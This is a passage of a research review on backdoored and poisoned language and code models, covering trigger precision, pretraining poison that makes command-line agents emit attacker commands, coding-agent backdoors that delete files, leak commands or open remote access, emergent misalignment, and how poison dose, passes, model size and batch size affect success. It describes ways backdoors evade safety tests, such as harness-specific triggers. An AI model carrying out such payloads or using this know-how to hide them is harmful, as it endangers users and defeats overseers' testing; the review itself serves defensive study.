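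The second backdoor was in the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Bullwinkel and colleagues found responsive to trigger fragments. The two results may be compatible, because a fragment still contains part of the original trigger, whereas a look-alike may lack the one token that the model relies on. The payloads and training data also differed, so a direct comparison would require testing both fragments and look-alikes on one backdoored model.

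By contrast, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that in models with backdoors for harmful requests, replacement trigger words also worked and the trigger's position in the prompt had little effect. Whether an inexact trigger works evidently depends on the individual backdoor.

The amount of poison may be one reason. In the prompt classifier that Lelle trained to react to a citation of an internet standard, 20 poison samples produced a success rate of 53% for the exact citation and 26% for citations of other standards in the same series. With 25 samples, the rates were 100% and 92%, so the stronger backdoor depended less on the exact wording. With 50 samples, changes to capital letters or spacing made no difference. A test on a weak backdoor could therefore underestimate how widely a stronger one would transfer. However, these figures come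 from single training runs and from a model that does not write code.

### A trigger rule in the prompt

Of the studies that report results by type of trigger, *AKRASIA* (Chua, Nambiar and colleagues, 2026) tests the most recent models, and it involves no training. In its threat model, an attacker intercepts a user's prompt, or runs a service that rewrites prompts, and adds a rule to it. The rule gives the trigger and what to do when it appears, with one example that contains the trigger and one that doesn't. Because the model is following instructions in its current input, the link between trigger and payload lasts only as long as that input is present.

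This shows how precisely a model applies an explicitly stated trigger rule. It can't show how far a model generalises from poison samples, because it isn't a learned backdoor.

The researchers used five types of trigger: dead code, a variant of dead code built from a small grammar, a comment made of rare words, a comment combined with dead code, and renamed variables. They tested code generation on 175 programming problems, with payloads such as installing a malicious package or sending out the user's network address. Their breakdown by trigger type comes from multiple-choice questions about code, where the attack succeeds if the model picks a wrong answer fixed in advance. All figures in the table are percentages, and the multiple-choice figures are averaged over three versions of the attack.

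| Model | Generated code, trigger present / absent | Multiple choice: comment | Comment plus dead code | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.7 / 7.3 | 98.4 | 97.3 | 73.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.2 / 34.5 | 45.6 | 16.9 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90.4 / 5.2 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 95.8 |
| GLM 5.2 | – | 96.2 | 94.5 | 55.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 80.3 / 11.3 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 43.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.7 / 20.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 59.0 |

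Renamed variables worked less well as triggers than comments in every model, possibly because new variable names look like any other code, while a comment full of rare words stands out. Every poisoned question for the combined trigger contained both parts, so the rates don't show whether one part alone would have activated the backdoor.

Triggers can be reused from one question to the next. For every type except renamed variables, the researchers generated one trigger from example questions unrelated to the test and inserted it into all the test questions, so the high rates for comments cover many different questions. But the rule in each prompt specified the same trigger, so the model only had to recognise a string already in its prompt. Renamed variables required a new trigger for each question, and the study gives no evidence that one question's names would work on another.

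The models also sometimes produced the payload when the trigger was absent from the problem. GPT-5.5 did so in 34.5% of these cases, only about 21 percentage points less often than when the trigger was present. Part of this may be due to the wording of the code-generation instruction. As printed in the appendix, it is to return an unmodified solution if "none" of the triggers "is absent", which is the opposite of what the researchers meant. The multiple-choice version is worded correctly. The code-generation figures may therefore reflect how each model handles a contradictory instruction as much as they reflect its precision.

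### Easier to find, harder to aim

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) points out that finding a trigger phrase by testing requires guessing it. The difficulty depends on how exact the guess must be. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² five-token sequences, far too many to try, but if one particular token is enough to trigger the backdoor, testing all 32,000 tokens would find it.

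Lelle's experiments show the same effect on a realistic scale. Lelle tested each classifier with a short list of phrases and calculated the gap between the most successful phrase and the average. When the list included citations from the same series as the trigger, but not the trigger itself, this gap separated all 30 poisoned classifiers from the four clean ones. When the list included no citations from that series, the gap identified 25 of the 30 at a threshold that raised no false alarms. The method failed completely for the trigger made of ordinary words, which worked only when several of them appeared together.

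The idea that a backdoor can be activated by triggers other than the original is older than language-model backdoors. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) constructed working triggers for poisoned classifiers without knowing the original trigger. They argued that anyone with access to the classifier can use such a backdoor, not only the attacker who planted it.

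A loose trigger also gives the attacker less control over who is affected. The vertical bar that activated the small Gemma model is an operator in Python and joins commands in a Unix shell. If a code model learned the same trigger for an insecure payload, it could produce insecure code for many programmers the attacker had no interest in.

The usual false activation rate can hide this problem. The Gemma models printed the hostile sentence in 0% to 7% of cases when the prompt lacked the trigger, presumably because few of those prompts contained a bar. Hu and colleagues ran a somewhat stricter check, replacing their Unicode trigger with a neutral identifier, and the payload appeared in at most 0.06% of samples. But a neutral identifier does not resemble the trigger, so this check does not test near misses either.

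Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can make a trigger more exact by training the model not to react to near misses. The backdoor would then be harder to find by guessing, but a small change in wording that the attacker had not foreseen could also stop it from working.

Studies of code models have not measured the payload rate on inputs chosen to resemble the trigger. For the year trigger, those inputs would include prompts that give the year as 2025, prompts that write the date out in words, and files where 2024 appears only in a copyright line. For a trigger that is a company's licence notice, they would include the same notice with another company's name.

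## From training text to chat answers and agent commands

A trigger may reach a chat assistant or an agent in a format that no poison sample had. The model may still produce the same payload, for example by issuing a command it had seen only in training text. The trigger may also bring out harmful behaviour that was absent from the training data, such as dangerous advice from a model trained to write insecure code. Experiments on agents have mostly measured how often the model issues the planted command, while research on "emergent misalignment" has looked for harmful behaviour beyond what was trained.

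### From documents to commands

Hu and colleagues tested an unusually indirect attack, in which poison in the pretraining text is meant to change the commands an agent later writes. They trained three Qwen3 models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of web text. In the main runs, 0.1% of that text was poison. They then turned each model into a command-line agent, which answers a plain-language request with a shell command. This later stage, called post-training, used only clean data.

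The backdoor had to work despite several differences between the poisoned documents and the users' requests. The documents contained both the trigger and the payload, but the models now had to respond to the trigger in a request by writing the command themselves. The requests were in a chat format that did not appear in the poisoned documents, and they covered different topics. After the poisoning and before these requests, the models had also been trained on more than 140,000 clean examples of how an assistant should answer.

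The researchers compared two kinds of poison. One was sample conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the payload. The other was ordinary prose that stated the link between trigger and payload as a fact. The table gives the share of prompts on which the finished agent produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts, with the rate for single attempts in brackets. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

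| Trigger and kind of poison | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company name in a path, prose | 13.1% (0.7%) | 51.9% (10.9%) | 92.7% (50.9%) |
| Company name in a path, conversations | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.3% (0.0%) | 3.2% (0.1%) |
| Unicode full stops, prose | 2.1% (0.1%) | 4.0% (0.4%) | 10.5% (1.8%) |
| Unicode full stops, conversations | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |

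The sample conversations hardly worked at all, even though they look much more like an agent's real input than the prose does. Hu and colleagues suggest that the conversations taught a habit of responding, which the later chat training overwrote, while the prose taught something closer to a belief, which nothing in the later training contradicted.

That is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The prose came in 50 styles and the conversations in only 20, so variety may account for part of the gap. Whatever the cause, a backdoor can work in a format unlike that of the poisoned training data.

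The average success rate rose with model size for both triggers when the poison was prose. For the company name, the largest model's lowest run (87.9%) was higher than the middle model's highest (83.5%). The trend is less certain for the Unicode trigger because the ranges overlap, with the largest model's three runs between 3.8% and 20.0% and the middle model's between 0.3% and 9.4%.

These rates count commands the agent wrote, not commands that ran, and each test was one request and one reply. In a longer session, an agent would have more chances to encounter the trigger, but also more preceding text that could influence its next command.

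### Clean training that brought the backdoor out

Post-training had three stages: supervised training on example answers, preference training for safety, and reinforcement learning on shell tasks. None of them removed the backdoor, and the supervised stage made it much more visible. For the largest model and the company-name trigger, the success rate within 32 attempts developed like this:

| Stage just completed | Average | Range over three runs |
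|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30.2% | 1.3–85.0% |
| Supervised training | 92.0% | 83.8–97.7% |
| Preference training | 91.3% | 82.5–97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% |

Hu and colleagues attribute the low rates after pretraining to the models not yet having learned the chat format. In at least one run, the model almost never produced the payload at that point, yet every run ended with a rate near 90%. Someone who tested only the pretrained model could easily have concluded that it had no backdoor.

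The later stages may not have trained against the backdoor. If the clean data never contains the trigger, training on it never penalises the payload when the trigger is present. For the Unicode trigger, the average did fall during reinforcement learning, from 13.8% to 10.5%, but the runs differed so much that this may be chance.

### How much the request contributes

In the largest model, the company name worked about nine times as often as the Unicode string, but the two tests used different requests. The company name appeared in setup requests, where downloading and running a script is natural. The Unicode string appeared in unrelated tasks, such as checking log files, and the researchers had deliberately excluded any that involved downloading or installing something.

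The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the trigger with the effect of the task. Putting the Unicode string into setup requests and the company name into log-file tasks would separate the two effects, but Hu and colleagues report no such test.

They did vary where the Unicode string appeared. In the main test, it was part of an attached message or log excerpt. Placing it at a random point in the request gave nearly the same result, 12.5% compared with 10.5% in the main test. The exact file path made little difference either. The largest agent produced the payload in 50.9% of single attempts with new paths and 50.0% with paths from the poison. The model had evidently learned to respond to the company's name in a path rather than to the particular paths it had read.

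Clean models never produced the payload, with or without a trigger, but this is a weak control because the payload includes the attacker's own web address, which a clean model was very unlikely to guess.

The test that replaces the Unicode string with a neutral identifier is more useful. In that test, at most 0.06% of individual outputs contained the payload. Over 32 attempts per prompt, the measure used for the success rates, the payload appeared for up to 1.0% of prompts. That is far below the largest model's success rate of 10.5%, but closer to the smallest model's 2.1%.

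### Success with very little poison

Hu and colleagues also trained the largest model with less poison, using prose and the Unicode trigger. With about 50,000 poisoned documents, or 0.01% of the training text, the finished agent produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts on 0.8% of prompts. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005%, the rate was 1.4%. The comparable run with 0.1% poison reached 20.0%.

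The smaller amount of poison is unlikely to be more effective. Each rate comes from a single training run and 1,000 prompts, and the 95% Wilson intervals overlap (0.4% to 1.6% and 0.8% to 2.3%). The researchers also attribute the reversal to noise.

The effect at 0.0005% is still real in that run, because the same tasks never produced the payload without the trigger. But only about 0.07% of single attempts succeeded, or one in 1,400, so an attacker would need the trigger to reach the agent very often.

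Another run shows that a single result is weak evidence. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on a smaller corpus, in which 50,000 poison documents made up 0.025% of the text. The Unicode trigger's final success rate was 20.8%. The three main runs with models of that size had four times the share of poison but reached at most 9.4%.

The 92.7% and 0.0005% figures belong to different triggers. For the company name, the more dangerous trigger, the researchers report only a few runs with small amounts of poison. After post-training, the largest model never produced the payload when trained on 250 poisoned documents, and neither did the middle one when trained on 2,500. The researchers did not test the largest model with any amount between 250 documents and the full dose, so nobody knows how much poison it takes for this trigger to start working.

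### Coding agents in unfamiliar repositories

Poison can also enter after pretraining. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned in *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, that poisoned datasets and published model checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. *Kerkoporta*, a study from the same month that shares three authors with the post, measured how far such a backdoor transfers.

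The attacker in this study trains an openly available model and publishes the result for others to download. The researchers trained two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on recorded coding sessions from Claude Code. Claude Code is one of several harnesses, programs that pass a model's commands to the computer and return the results. In the poisoned sessions, the agent read something containing an invented keyword and then issued a harmful command.

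The study tested three payloads separately. One deleted the project's files, another leaked every command the user typed, and the third opened the computer to remote access. Unlike Hu and colleagues, the researchers let the agents run their commands in isolated environments and counted an attack as successful only if it took effect.

Each model was tested on held-out tasks from the collection that supplied the training sessions and on new tasks in five public repositories. The ranges cover the three payloads.

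| Model and number of poisoned sessions | Held-out tasks | New repositories |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, about 600 | 85.9–95.3% | 32.7–63.4% |
| 4 billion parameters, about 1,200 | 85.9–95.3% | 84.4–94.8% |
| 9 billion parameters, about 600 | 95.3–100.0% | 49.2–58.4% |
| 9 billion parameters, about 1,200 | 93.8–100.0% | 84.1–94.0% |

Doubling the amount of poisoned data barely changed the success rate on held-out tasks, which was already close to 100%, but it greatly improved transfer to new repositories. With about 240 poisoned sessions or fewer, the one payload tested never worked in the new repositories, although it sometimes worked on held-out tasks. Testing only on held-out tasks would have missed most of this difference.

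Poisoned sessions made up roughly 17% or 25% of the training examples, since each had a clean counterpart and there were about 2,400 other clean sessions. These shares are large but realistic for an attacker who controls the training. They cannot be compared with the 0.1% in the pretraining study, which is a share of tokens in a far larger corpus.

Attack success also varied widely between repositories, which the averages don't show. With the smaller amount of poison, the 4-billion-parameter model carried out the attacks in 90% to 95% of runs in one repository and in no runs in another. The form of the trigger does not explain these differences. In two repositories the agent read the keyword in a file, but the file-deleting attack succeeded every time in one and never in the other.

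Each repository supplied only one task, which the researchers ran 20 times, so the averages cover just five situations.

The published rates also exclude runs in which the agent never saw the keyword. For the command-leaking payload and the larger amount of poison, the smaller model's average was 94.8%, but the attack succeeded in 85 of all 100 runs. The lower figure is a better estimate of what would happen to a user, though the higher one is more useful for studying what the trigger does.

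False activations were rare. In matched runs without the keyword, the agents issued the payload under only one combination of model, payload and amount of poison. Under that combination, they issued it in only one repository, in 25% of the runs there.

### Success on familiar tasks without transfer

*Kerkoporta* includes an experiment that separates learning the training tasks from learning a backdoor that transfers. Qwen3.5 writes out its reasoning before it acts, and the reasoning in the poison samples mentioned the trigger. The researchers removed those passages, kept the rest of the training the same and repeated the test with the command-leaking payload.

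| Model and poison samples | Held-out tasks | New repositories |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, with the reasoning | 85.9% | 94.8% |
| 4 billion parameters, without it | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| 9 billion parameters, with the reasoning | 93.8% | 84.1% |
| 9 billion parameters, without it | 60.9% | 0.0% |

Without the reasoning, the larger model still carried out the attack in most of the familiar tasks, but never in a new repository. It must have linked the payload to something the training tasks shared. The researchers conclude that a backdoor in this setting needs explicit reasoning to transfer, at least with their method. They add that larger models might not need it.

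That qualification matters because Hu and colleagues' agents learned their backdoor from prose, without any such reasoning. But the agents were not trained to reason at length before acting, and they only had to write a single command.

### The same backdoor in another harness

The trigger also worked when the researchers moved the poisoned models to harnesses that did not appear in the poisoned sessions. They used the larger amount of poison and changed nothing else.

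| Model | Claude Code | Pi | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 97.0% | 74.0% | 37.3% |
| 9 billion parameters | 91.0% | 77.0% | 63.0% |

The harnesses describe their tools to the model differently. Pi runs shell commands through a tool much like the one in Claude Code, whereas Codex expects a command in two parts. The researchers think the two-part format explains the sharper drop in Codex, because the model has to write the payload in a form it did not learn.

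Something in the harness besides the form of the command must also affect the trigger, perhaps the standing instructions or the way the harness displays files. In one repository, the smaller model carried out the attack in all of its Claude Code runs but in none of its Pi runs, although the two harnesses have similar shell tools. The larger model succeeded in 80% of its Pi runs there.

The researchers also deliberately prevented this transfer by training models to react to the keyword only if the harness offered a particular tool. With the tool available in Claude Code, the attack succeeded in 62.8% of cases for the smaller model and 95.0% for the larger one. Without the tool, or in Pi, it never succeeded even with the keyword present, so a safety test that used the right keyword in the wrong harness would have missed the backdoor.

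Further training on ordinary tasks did not remove the backdoor here either. In the smaller model, the backdoor's success rate was 94.8% before a short period of reinforcement learning and 96.2% after. The model also scored 35.6% on a test of terminal tasks, compared with 31.0% for the clean model, which would give users a reason to choose the backdoored one.

### Insecure code and questions about other subjects

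The researchers in all of these agent tests looked for a command they had planted, whereas Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, looked for behaviour that was absent from their training data. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

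In a further experiment, the training data paired requests containing a trigger with insecure code and all other requests with secure code. The models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions only when the trigger was present. Because all the training examples were code, the models could not simply have linked programming in general with bad behaviour.

Most studies of this effect use the same eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes nonsense.

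This kind of trigger can also arise unintentionally. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models the eight questions, both normally and with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o: normal / Python format | GPT-4.1: normal / Python format |
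|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% / 22.3% | under 2.1% / 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% / 25.0% | under 2.1% / 43.3% |

The questions were still about money, boredom and wishes, and only the requested format resembled the training data. GPT-4o without this training gave no misaligned answers under the same instruction, so the format alone did not cause them. The researchers saw the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model.

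This is weaker evidence of a precise trigger than the deliberate experiment provides. All the code in the mixture was insecure and all the conversations were harmless, so any hint of programming reliably identified the bad examples, and nothing in the training pushed the models to learn a narrower condition.

Later training on harmless conversations reduced the effect but did not quite remove it. Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4o models trained only on insecure code and further trained them on 10,000 such conversations. With the Python instruction, 0.41% of answers (roughly ten of 2,400) were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without the instruction. The remaining risk on these questions was therefore low.

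### A trigger in the standing instructions

Another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues comes close to an ordinary backdoor. Every training example paired insecure code with a system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation) describing the assistant as malicious and evil. This was meant to prevent emergent misalignment by giving the model an explanation for the bad code. As intended, the trained GPT-4.1 models gave few misaligned answers without a system prompt.

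But misaligned answers reappeared under several harmless system prompts, including one that told the model to seek the truth. The highest rate in this experiment was about 31%. Neither the original model nor one trained on secure code reacted this way to the harmless prompts. The misaligned models had apparently learned to respond to a much wider range of system prompts than the one in their training data.

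The effect was smaller with a dataset in which users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when an unrelated question mentioned preparing a class, and almost never otherwise. For GPT-4o, the rate was 0.3%, so the result depends on the model as well as the data.

### Replications and their limits

Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, tested planned triggers on three open-weight models. The training data was bad medical advice, not code, and every request asked for the answer between two tags. There were no harmless examples for contrast. On the eight standard questions, the rates of misaligned answers were:

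| Model | With the trigger | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 13.0% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 12.2% | 1.0% |

The separation was less clear when the training data was risky financial advice, with 6% to 16% of answers misaligned even without the trigger. Saxena suggests that financial ideas are harder to confine to one context because they overlap more with general knowledge.

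The eight questions also do not test the behaviour that the models learned directly. Saxena does not report how often the models gave bad medical advice when asked medical questions without the tags, so the trigger may have controlled only the spread to other subjects.

Rewording the request for tags roughly halved the effect in the Qwen model, from 21.8% to 10–11%. Saxena takes this as evidence that the model responds to the meaning of the trigger. But every rewording still named the same two tags, so the model may have reacted mainly to those names.

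The effect may not be general. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open-weight models on the original insecure code, without a trigger. The average rate of misaligned answers to the eight questions was 0.00. Discriminatory answers increased on a wider set of tests, so the training had some effect. The researchers trained each model only once, with a fairly light method, and heavier training might have given a different result.

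A score of zero on these questions may also mean either that the models did not become misaligned or that their misalignment appears only in contexts that resemble code. Dubiński and colleagues' models looked equally harmless until the researchers asked for a Python string. Domingues and colleagues removed test questions about the subject of the training data to measure the spread of misalignment to other subjects. This makes sense for their purpose, but it makes a hidden coding trigger harder to find.

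### The planted command and the unplanned answer

In the pretraining study, the payload carried over unchanged from prose to an agent's commands. *Kerkoporta* shows a payload carrying over unchanged from one coding harness to another. In the emergent misalignment experiments, the same trigger produced different behaviour, as models that had learned to write insecure code gave harmful answers about other subjects.

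Testing for one kind of behavior does not rule out the other. A text search reliably finds a planted command, but it would miss dangerous advice from the same agent. Scoring the model's advice would not show whether it still writes insecure code, and Dubiński and colleagues discarded answers that contained code in some of their tests. Hu and colleagues counted only the planted command, so their results don't show whether a company's name in a path would also change the agent's answers to unrelated questions.

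Neither kind of experiment tests a chat assistant or agent that writes a new vulnerability to suit each project. The agents' payloads were fixed commands, which a model can reproduce from memory once it recognises the trigger. An insecure function has to fit the surrounding program, and Hu and colleagues say it is an open question whether backdoors planted during pretraining can produce one that does.

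## Which training choices strengthen or weaken transfer

A backdoor's success rate applies only to the training setup in which it was measured, including the amount of poisoned data, the number of passes over the data, and the model's size. Several studies changed one of these settings and kept the rest fixed. They mostly agree that the amount of clean data matters little and that long training can weaken a backdoor, but they disagree about the effect of model size.

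### The number of poison samples and their share

An attacker who plants files in public repositories controls how many to plant, but not how much other code the model trains on. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore kept their 160 poison files fixed and enlarged the clean set. The table shows attack@10 averaged over the four weaknesses and three passes.

| Attack | 80,000 files (0.2% poison) | 160,000 files (0.1% poison) |
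|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE | 41.88% | 36.25% |
| COVERT | 41.25% | 34.79% |
| TROJANPUZZLE | 20.42% | 20.00% |

Halving the share of poisoned files lowered the rates for two of the variants by about six points, which could be chance with 160 test prompts. The path traversal tests used sets of up to 240,000 files, of which 0.067% were poisoned. The best rates in that largest set were 77.5%, 80% and 55%, compared with 80%, 80% and 55% in the smallest set, a difference of one prompt out of 40.

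Some clean files contain the secure call, so adding clean files also adds secure examples. Judging by how often the call occurs elsewhere in the dataset, the smallest set probably had about 30 such files and the largest about 90. If so, tripling the number of secure examples made no visible difference either.

Souly and colleagues found the same insensitivity at a much larger scale. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. At every size, 250 poison documents were enough to install the backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

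The trigger in those runs was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and the payload was gibberish. The researchers tested the models by appending the trigger to 300 text openings kept out of training and measuring how improbable the continuation became. The backdoor transferred to new text, but only with the exact trigger.

The figure of 250 documents comes from a backdoor that produces gibberish, so it is weak evidence about insecure code. Gibberish does not have to fit its surroundings, but a vulnerable function has to compile and do roughly what the programmer wanted. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more samples. The agent pretraining study by Hu and colleagues suggests it might, because 250 documents produced no working company-name backdoor in the finished agent. The weak dependence on clean data may carry over to code, since the path traversal trial also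 shows it.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger phrase, using 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In all three cases it took between 50 and 90 poison samples to reach 80% success. They fitted the results with

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β),

where n is the number of training examples and β the number of poison samples. Solving for a rate of 80% gives a β that grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises it by only about a sixth. (The formula's absolute values are lower than the measured ones, so only its shape is of much use.)

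However, a fixed number of poison samples does not always suffice as the training set grows. Wang and colleagues poisoned models that describe Java functions in a sentence, using a fixed false description as the payload. This task is not code generation, and copying one sentence is easier than writing a plausible vulnerability. With 10,000 training functions, the attack's success rate generally rose from zero to over 80% as the number of poison samples increased from three to nine. When the trigger was a fixed piece of dead code, 20 samples gave an 82.9% success rate in the CodeT5 model with 300,000 training functions, but only 2.2% with 454,451. In another model, PLBART, 20 samples never worked in training sets of 100,000 or more functions.

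Clean data may matter much only when there is barely enough poisoned data to implant the backdoor. The drop from 82.9% to 2.2% is so abrupt that an unlucky training run could also explain part of it.

All of these tests used new inputs much like the training data. Transfer to less similar inputs may take more poison. In *Kerkoporta*, doubling the number of poisoned sessions barely changed the attack's success on familiar tasks but greatly improved it in new repositories. A small dose can also teach a model the payload without teaching it when to use it. In the licence-notice experiments by Rubel and colleagues, 0.2% poison made insecure code more common with or without the trigger, and the trigger controlled the behaviour only when the dose was raised to 2%.

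### Passes over the training data

In the path traversal trial by Aghakhani and colleagues, longer training weakened all three variants of the attack. Between the second and tenth passes, attack@10 fell from 72.5% to 45% for SIMPLE, from 77.5% to 50% for COVERT, and from 52.5% to 17.5% for TROJANPUZZLE.

Wang and colleagues saw a similar decline in their summarisers when only five training samples were poisoned. With the fixed trigger, the attack's success rate on CodeT5+ fell from over 90% after four training passes to about 25% after ten. Too few passes were also ineffective, as the other two models had almost no backdoor after three. When 5% of the samples were poisoned, a single pass was enough for more than 99% success.

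They suggest that with so few samples, the model memorises each one whole and no longer responds to the trigger in new surroundings. This would also fit the code-completion trial, whose 160 poison files were made up of 16 copies of each of ten base files. In SIMPLE the copies were identical, so after ten passes the model had trained on each of the ten texts 160 times.

Another measurement by Aghakhani and colleagues gives some independent support for overfitting. They measured perplexity, a score that rises as a model finds text less predictable, on 10,000 ordinary files outside the training set. Between the first and third passes, it rose from 4.15 to 4.39 for the SIMPLE path traversal model and from 4.21 to 4.63 for a model fine-tuned on clean data alone. The models were thus fitting the entire training set too closely, not just the poison.

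Another possible explanation is that the model also became more likely to write the secure call, because each pass repeats the clean files that contain it. Testing on the base files could help distinguish the two explanations. Memorisation would keep the payload frequent there while it became rarer in new files, whereas a stronger tendency to write the secure call should make the payload rarer in both. Neither study reports this comparison, which would require only more testing on saved checkpoints and no new training.

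### Model size

The pretraining study found that larger agents were far more affected, but Aghakhani and colleagues found that a CodeGen model with 2.7 billion parameters was slightly less affected than one with 350 million. SIMPLE's attack@10, averaged over three passes, was 35.42% in the larger model, about six percentage points lower than in the smaller one.

The averages hide a difference in timing, which appears when the rates are separated by pass. (Some of the figures below follow from averages and differences that the paper gives.)

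| Attack and model | One pass | Two passes | Three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE, 350 million | 43.1% | 45.6% | 36.9% |
| SIMPLE, 2.7 billion | 40.6% | 36.9% | 28.8% |
| TROJANPUZZLE, 350 million | 18.1% | 26.3% | 16.9% |
| TROJANPUZZLE, 2.7 billion | 26.9% | 13.8% | 15.0% |

After one pass, the larger model was about level with the smaller one on SIMPLE and ahead on TROJANPUZZLE. It fell behind only in later passes. It may have learned the backdoor sooner and begun to overfit sooner, in which case its worse result reflects the number of passes. This explanation is tentative, because most of the individual gaps are small enough to be chance.

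Memorisation could partly explain why the two studies differ. Hu and colleagues used roughly half a million varied poison documents, and a model is much less likely to memorise individual texts from that set than from ten files copied 16 times.

The kind of transfer also differed. Their agents had to turn prose into a shell command, which a more capable model is likely to do better. TROJANPUZZLE is the most demanding of the three completion attacks because the model must assemble a payload it has never seen whole. It is also the one where the larger CodeGen model did better after a single pass. In the copying tests by Rubel and colleagues, larger models did better on arbitrary words, but not consistently on real payloads. A larger model may learn the attacker's rule better but also have stronger tendencies that compete with it.

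Souly and colleagues cannot isolate the effect of model size, because their larger models also trained on more clean text and the two effects could have cancelled out. They got similar results when they trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, which makes a large hidden effect of clean data less likely. They also cite Bowen and colleagues, who found larger models easier to poison. To isolate the effect of size for insecure code, an experiment would have to train models of several sizes on the same varied poisoned examples and test them after every training pass.

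### The choice of samples

Researchers have usually chosen which files to poison at random. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* compares this with choosing them by a score. The score measures how much a model's support for the payload changes when the trigger in an input is masked or replaced with something harmless. A large change suggests that this support comes from the trigger rather than another property of the sample.

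Two of the paper's three tasks are classification. In the third, code repair, the model receives a buggy Java function and writes a corrected one. The payload is a fixed patch containing an infinite loop, and only an exact match counts. Averaged over five kinds of trigger, success on test functions was:

| Poison samples | Random choice | Choice by score |
|---|---|---|
| About 93 (0.20%) | 57.3% | 77.0% |
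| About 116 (0.25%) | 90.4% | 93.5% |
| About 140 (0.30%) | 93.2% | 95.9% |

The choice of samples mattered at the lowest dose but hardly at all at higher doses. Adding about 23 random samples had a larger effect than carefully choosing the original 93.

For interpreting the older studies, the spread in results is probably more important than the average. At the lowest poison dose, results with random samples had a standard deviation of 24 to 36 percentage points between runs, depending on the trigger, so the same attack could nearly fail in one run and succeed in the next. The CodeGen trials used ten base files for each weakness, so some of the differences between weaknesses may reflect which files the researchers happened to draw.

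Better selection of poisoned samples has not been shown to improve backdoor transfer. The test functions came from the same collection as the training data, and the payload was always identical. A score that favours samples where the model relies on the trigger might produce a backdoor that depends less on the surrounding code, but this has not been tested on other projects.

Varying the trigger from sample to sample makes a backdoor less reliable because the model has a vaguer pattern to learn. Wang and colleagues compared a fixed line of dead code, lines generated from a small grammar, and comments written by a language model to suit each function. When little of the training data was poisoned, the fixed line worked best and the tailored comments worst. The comments also caused the most false activations, up to 1.2% when 10% of the data was poisoned.

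### Paired clean examples

Poisoned data often includes clean counterparts that show the model when not to produce the payload. Tran and colleagues took this furthest. They paired each vulnerable script in the trigger's formatting style with an unformatted version that had a secure answer, and each secure script with a version in the trigger style that had a vulnerable answer. Each program therefore appeared with both kinds of answer, so the model could not choose between them based on the program's subject.

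In principle, such pairs should make a backdoor more selective and better at reaching new files, because the trigger is the only reliable clue left. The evidence is indirect, because none of the studies discussed here trained the same code backdoor with and without its pairs. Bullwinkel and colleagues changed the content of their secure examples but did not remove them, and the models then no longer wrote insecure code when the year was missing. Saxena used no harmless examples and still got a fairly clean separation between triggered and untriggered behavior in two of three chat models, so pairs are not always necessary.

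### Batch size, learning rate and adapter size

During training, a model processes examples in batches and adjusts its parameters once per batch. Wang and colleagues found that, with 0.1% poison, average attack success fell from over 80% with one example per batch to under 5% with 32. A poison sample alone in its batch determines the whole adjustment, but in a batch of 32 it contributes only a small part.

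They recommend larger batches as a precaution, but their comparison is flawed because it kept the number of passes over the training data the same. The models with the largest batches therefore received about 3,100 weight updates instead of 100,000. PLBART barely learned to summarise, scoring 2.7 for matching human descriptions, compared with 18.3 in normal training. A model that has not learned its main task has had little chance to learn a backdoor. The other two models lost only a couple of points, so undertraining is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Still, Aghakhani and colleagues used batches of 96 and implanted their backdoors without trouble.

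When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned samples in each batch, the models needed more poisoned samples in total to learn the backdoor. The researchers suspect that learning it depends on the number of successive training updates that include poison, which would also explain part of the batch-size effect.

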